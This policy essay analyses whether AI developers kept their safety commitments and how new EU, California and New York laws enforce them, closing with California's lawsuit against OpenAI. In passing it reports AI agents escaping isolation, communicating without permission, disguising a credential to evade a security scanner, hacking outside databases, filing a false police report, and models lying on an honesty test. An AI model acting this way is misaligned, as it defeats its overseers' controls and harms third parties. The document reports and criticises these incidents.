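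The requirement as quoted contains no condition about autonomy, so the Midas Project's interpretation is more natural. Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz also concluded that the wording was unambiguous. OpenAI may well have intended the narrower meaning, but its lack of a reliable test for autonomy weakens that defence. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have applied the safeguards.

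On the published evidence, OpenAI appears to have broken the promise as written. The breach is less clear than a missed deadline would be because the framework lets the company decide which safeguards are strong enough, and no independent body could settle the dispute before the release. But OpenAI knew before the release that its measures might not seem to comply. It could have corrected the framework and explained the change then, so that readers could judge the narrower rule on its merits.

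### Late and missing safety reports

It is easy to tell when a company hasn't published a document it promised. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai, which both signed the Seoul commitments, to publish a safety framework.

xAI published its framework late. Gallagher reports that its first version, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, and that a more complete one followed in August, six months after the deadline. The August version included an unusually clear limit. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a MASK score of 71.9 per cent.

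xAI answered that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that loss of control is arguably a greater risk with a model that can act by itself. An exemption for coding models might still be reasonable if xAI had other tests for them, but a company should write an exemption into its policy before it needs one. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just within the limit. Even on a test with 1,000 independent questions, chance alone could shift that score by about three percentage points either way, so it would not establish that the model's true rate was below half.

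Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but did not publish a model card, a short report on the model and its safety, until about three weeks later. Google had signed the White House commitment to report publicly on its models' abilities and safety. It said that the release was experimental and that documentation would come later. The commitment may allow such a delay, but calling the release experimental did not protect anyone, because people could already use and misuse the model.

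In February 2026 Google faced a complaint about whether it had properly tested an update to Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer reasoning. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance".

When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been using Gemini 3.1 Pro all along.

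The timing is only circumstantial evidence of an unannounced model, and longer reasoning could explain part of the higher score. If Google ran suitable tests before the launch, it may have kept its promise. But to confirm that, outsiders would need to see the results and know which model Google tested, and the spokesperson's two answers did not settle either point.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a firm "if-then" commitment to put the required safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a certain level of ability. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge to pause before that pledge had required Anthropic to stop a model. There is no public evidence that Anthropic broke the pledge while it was in force.

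Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason, saying that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

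Karnofsky's argument implies that a strict rule can distort the evidence needed to apply it. If a positive test result would stop a company's most valuable project, the people interpreting the test have a strong reason to prefer a negative one. Instead of dropping the pledge, Anthropic could have let an outside evaluator decide whether a model had reached the threshold. That would have been difficult in February, before METR had placed anyone inside a developer, but it became more practical after METR received broad access in October.

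The competitive argument is also incomplete. Even if its rivals continued, a pause would prevent harm from Anthropic's own model, including theft of the weights or sabotage during internal use. Whether that benefit outweighs the risk of letting less careful developers take the lead depends on how dangerous the model is, so there should be some level of danger at which Anthropic would stop regardless of its competitors.

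Anthropic weakened its pledge, and the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that others could verify. They did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

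Both companies later stopped some training without waiting for anyone else, which shows that a company can act without a firm pledge. However, they did so after models had already crossed boundaries, whereas Anthropic's original pledge was meant to stop work before an inadequately protected model caused harm.

Gallagher also criticises Anthropic for writing a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy California's law instead of submitting its more detailed policy. She says the compliance document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic can therefore change its more detailed promises more freely than those in the compliance document.

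### A promise that cost Anthropic a contract

Companies do sometimes keep a commitment even when it costs them money. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The refusal is stronger evidence of commitment than a published policy, because Anthropic gave up business that a less restrictive company could have taken.

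The refusal concerned how a customer could use a model, so it does not show that Anthropic would stop training one. It also did not settle how the military actually used the model. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, faced questions about the model's possible role in a US strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, and conceded that he did not know how the military had used it. He maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a person had made the final decision.

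Those two statements are hard to reconcile. Anthropic could read the terms of a proposed contract and reject them, but it could not verify what happened afterwards without information from the military. It kept its promise in the negotiations, but outsiders have no good way to check whether the military stayed within Anthropic's limits.

OpenAI also accepted delays in 2026, when it halted some work on Astra and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It is less clear how much written commitments influenced those decisions, because the company had other reasons to act, including the risk of another damaging incident.

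### Explaining the gaps

Competition is the best-supported explanation for the weaker pause pledges. Kaplan and Karnofsky both describe it, and the Institute found that some companies had made their promises conditional on what competitors do. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted the problem in July 2024, arguing that companies need so much money for training that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns.

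Competition does not explain every gap. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, companies in the same market scored from 8 to 34 per cent, and some of the missing measures would cost little. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. A company could appoint a risk executive without delaying a launch, unless the executive found a problem that justified a delay.

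Immature methods are a better explanation for vague thresholds. OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy, and Anthropic had similar trouble with AI research. The scores fit this explanation, since even the leading practices combined would earn only 39 per cent for risk analysis and evaluation, compared with 75 per cent for governance, where AI companies can copy established practice from other industries. But companies can name the person who can stop a release, and publish the results of tests they have already done, without any new science.

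Ambiguous wording contributed to the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. A company may word a commitment loosely because it does not yet know which test will work, or because it wants to avoid being held to a precise promise. Clearer wording would help only partly. xAI, for example, had set a numerical limit but still argued that the limit did not cover the model it wanted to release.

These problems are harder to correct when safety staff have little authority. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and the Institute recommends removing that power. A safety officer who could block a launch might have made OpenAI resolve the wording of its framework before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. But Anthropic dropped its pause pledge even though it scored 75 per cent for documenting an executive risk officer, far more than any other company. An officer can enforce an existing rule but offers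 less protection when the company's leaders agree to change it.

### Telling learning from retreat

Companies can reasonably argue that their policies should change as they learn. If a company could never revise a promise, it would have a strong reason to make only vague ones. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, several people said voluntary commitments were a good first step because companies could adopt them faster than governments could pass laws, and because policymakers could see how they worked.

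The reason for a revision is the best guide to whether a company is learning or retreating from its commitments. A company is learning if it replaces a test that turned out to measure the wrong ability, but retreating if the test works and it removes the rule because it no longer wants the burden of acting on the result. A company that has learned should be able to identify the new evidence and explain how the new rule protects against the same harm. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened commitments without clear justification. They warn that outsiders cannot easily tell learning from retreat without a published record of changes and the reasons for them.

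Timing is also relevant, though less conclusive. A company that relaxes a limit just as a model approaches it deserves suspicion, but it may have discovered only then that its test does not work. It could reduce the suspicion by applying the old limit to the current model and the new one only to later models. Over several years, a company that responds to evidence should also sometimes tighten its rules. OpenAI did so after the Hugging Face breach by requiring monitoring in more of its training and testing.

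Anthropic's February rewrite of its commitments was partly a justified revision and partly a retreat. It introduced regular risk reports, which give outsiders more to examine, and the company had evidence that its old threshold for AI research was becoming hard to measure. But it dropped its pledge to pause mainly because of competition and pressure on staff. Those may make a pledge difficult to keep, but neither is evidence that the models had become less dangerous or that another safeguard could replace a pause. Dropping the pledge was therefore a retreat, even if Anthropic's leaders were right that pausing while competitors continued would have done little good.

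Companies would find it harder to present a weaker commitment as a lesson learned if someone else had to approve the change. Gallagher points to financial reporting in the United States, where an independent board overseen by a federal regulator writes the accounting standards, so a company cannot rewrite a rule it finds inconvenient. AI developers have no equivalent body, but they could send proposed changes to their outside evaluators and publish the evaluators' comments before the changes take effect.

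## Legal duties and their enforcement

Governments have begun to turn some of these voluntary promises into legal duties. Developers still largely write their own frameworks, but European and US state authorities can now penalise a company that fails to publish one, ignores it or misleads the public about it.

### Which developers the laws cover

Legislators needed a way to identify the most powerful models before anyone had tested them, so they used the amount of computation in training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and places its main duties on developers with large revenues. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's approach closely.

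| Law | Who has the main duties | When it applies | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk on the EU market | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with annual revenue over $500 million | Since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
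| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The maximum European fine for a company with €50 billion in annual turnover would be €1.5 billion, whereas a single violation in California could cost it no more than $1 million. Delaying a major release for a day could easily cost a large developer more than $1 million, so the California fine alone gives it little reason to wait.

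Computation is also only a rough guide to danger. A small model trained on specialised biological data could stay below both limits and still help someone make a weapon.

### The duty to publish a framework and follow it

Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company sets and tests capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, protects unreleased model weights and decides whether to release a model. The company must review it at least once a year and, within 30 days of an important change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change. This gives outsiders some of the evidence they need to tell whether the company is acting on something it learned or weakening a commitment.

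California's SB 53 does not set risk thresholds or define how much risk is acceptable. The state can penalise a company that promises in its framework to test a model every month but tests it only twice a year, though the same two tests may comply if the company promised only to test "as appropriate". The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

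The EU AI Act requires providers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, regardless of what they have promised. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a detailed way to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show compliance in some other way.

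Signatories must always assess four systemic risks: CBRN harm, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. A company therefore cannot exclude manipulation just because it is hard to measure, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's own criteria for selecting risks had allowed.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents and access to a model, and to evaluate the model directly or through independent experts. The Commission can also order a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have none of these powers, because they work under agreements with the companies.

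### Internal use

A developer can cause serious harm with a model that it never sells, and the two main laws treat this risk differently. SB 53 requires the framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including those that arise when a model gets around oversight. A large developer must also send summaries of its assessments of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

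The EU AI Act mainly applies to models on the European market. Its recitals suggest that a model used purely for internal processes may fall outside the rules if those processes are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. Signatories to the Code also assess risks during development, but for models they intend to release. European law is therefore harder to apply than Californian law to a research model that the company always meant to keep internal, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

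### Incident reports

California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. Under the European Code, the deadline for a first report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

California's definition of an incident covers four situations: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

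Nobody is known to have died or been injured in the Hugging Face breach, and its cost was apparently far below the $1 billion in property damage that SB 53 treats as catastrophic. To count under the law, the breach would probably have to qualify as deception. The agents escaped their isolation and communicated without permission, but lawyers could dispute whether that was deception or only rule-breaking. OpenAI's long-running model, which disguised a credential to get past a security scanner, fits the description better. Even then, the episode would have to demonstrate a higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer's own staff would make the initial judgment.

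A duty to report all serious escapes, whether or not they caused injury, would leave less room for judgement. It would also produce many reports of minor failures, but minor failures are often the best warning of a larger one. In OpenAI's case, the escapes in May and June came before the breach.

### Audits

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028. California's SB 53 does not, and requires only that large developers describe how they use outside assessors. The European Code calls for independent outside evaluation of models with systemic risk, except in some cases, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

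An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether the people named in its framework approved the release. The value of an audit will depend on the auditor's access to internal records, how precise the framework is, and whether there are enough qualified auditors by 2028.

### How OpenAI separates its legal duties from its own policy

OpenAI now has two frameworks. It designed the Frontier Governance Framework to meet what it calls the "baseline legal requirements" of California and the EU. The Preparedness Framework covers its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI names OpenAI OpCo LLC as the company responsible for SB 53, and OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees systemic risk, as the one responsible for the European Code.

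The legal document is stricter in some respects. It sets a much lower bar for severe harm and covers manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework dropped. It also has three tiers for loss of control. At the second tier, a model does work roughly equal to a human expert's and can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought. At the third, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is escaping human control.

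OpenAI has not attached particular safeguards to these tiers, which makes them less useful. It promises to tailor measures "as appropriate" and not to deploy a model whose residual risk is unacceptable, and it describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. The Preparedness Framework is firmer because it requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level.

OpenAI also promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. For its most capable models in the EU, it will decide every six months whether to update its report. It can skip an update if, for example, the model's abilities have not materially changed or a more capable model is due for release within a month. If that release is delayed, the report could stay out of date for longer.

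SB 53 and OpenAI's legal framework differ most on internal use. SB 53 gives circumvention of oversight as one example of a risk from internal use. OpenAI's framework covers internal models only in some cases of such circumvention, so it appears narrower than the law. Theft of an internal model's weights could also cause a catastrophe, although OpenAI covers the protection of weights in a separate section on security.

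Keeping the documents separate lets OpenAI try new methods in its own policy without making each one a legal obligation. But the public may read both documents as promises, while regulators can most easily enforce the one with fewer specific safeguards.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach in August 2026. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court.

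The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites two general laws on its first page. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is a Civil Code section on public nuisances, meaning harms that affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. California used both laws long before frontier AI existed, and neither requires the state to show that a model crossed a capability threshold.

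The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that testing was strictly controlled. It calls the breach "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked or gained unauthorised access to code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases containing health information. In another alleged incident, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

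California alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Bonta described the breach as "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been brief escapes that harmed nobody, but outsiders cannot tell without a list of the incidents.

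According to the complaint, OpenAI answered California's subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. NPR reports that the state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that California seemed to be singling out the company for a problem that all the major developers had found. He cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and its stronger safeguards, and said the company had worked constructively with the attorney general (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

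No court had ruled on these allegations when the case was reported in mid-November. OpenAI itself reported some of the underlying facts, including the missed warnings and the removal of safeguards for testing. The harder questions are whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack and whether its public assurances were misleading. Similar incidents at other developers may make OpenAI's conduct look less unusual, but they could equally support California's claim that the danger was foreseeable.

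California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted each person who received a misleading assurance. A court order on testing would probably affect safety more than the penalties would, because it could require monitoring or isolation before an experiment starts.

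Private groups are trying to use the same law against the wider industry. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other organisations name Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies as defendants in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The groups allege, among other things, that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they themselves lost money or property, which may be difficult for groups whose main concern is a future catastrophe.

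### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump planned to name someone to oversee it.

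Trump called the Accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but the Accord itself sets no legal penalty for companies that break it. The Accord could still influence how companies act. OpenAI linked its embedded evaluators to it, and a common requirement for outside auditors would make it harder for one company to refuse them. A signatory that falsely told customers it was complying might also face a claim under a state's consumer-protection law. Because that claim would rest on deception, a company could avoid it by openly admitting that it had not complied.

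### Do enforceable promises lead companies to promise less?

Enforcement gives a company a reason to keep a promise that has become inconvenient. A safety officer who wants to delay a launch can point to a legal duty as well as a company policy, and the company's lawyers have a reason to support the delay. Enforcement can also lead companies to disclose more. If California's account is accurate, OpenAI disclosed the total of more than 80 incidents to an attorney general with subpoena power, after voluntarily publishing much less.

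But a company can also reduce its legal risk by promising less. The false-advertising concern that Lily Li described is stronger when a statute requires a company to follow its own framework. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote separate compliance documents that contain fewer specific commitments on safeguards than their main policies. They may have done this to reduce their legal risk, although they also needed documents that used the laws' definitions.

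Liability may discourage companies from speaking candidly about risks, as well as from making promises. In their complaint, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and other plaintiffs quote the companies' warnings against them, including a statement in Anthropic's stock-market filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Lawyers who read the complaint may advise other companies to describe their risks in milder terms. Securities law limits how far a company can soften its warnings in a filing to investors, but no similar duty covers an executive's essay or a research blog.

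Anthropic's warning also implies that liability has limits. If no insurer or company could pay for a catastrophe, damages could not fully compensate the victims, and the threat of them could not fully deter developers from taking the risk. This gives legislators a strong reason to impose duties that apply before anyone is harmed.

Companies have the strongest incentive to promise less when a law enforces only the commitments they have chosen to write. The incentive is much weaker for duties that apply whatever a company writes, such as reporting incidents, assessing a fixed list of risks or giving a regulator access. OpenAI's legal framework, which again covers manipulation as a risk, supports this distinction. But without defined levels of AI capability, a legal list of risks can require a company to address a risk without committing it to a response.

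Legislators could close more of that gap by requiring a few specific terms in every framework: a named person who can stop a model, a minimum level of monitoring for internal agents, and a deadline for testing after a major change. Companies could still promise more, and the law could protect those that did from penalties if they promptly disclosed and corrected a failure. SB 53 offers some protection of this kind by exempting good-faith statements, but the exemption does not cover a company's failure to follow its framework.
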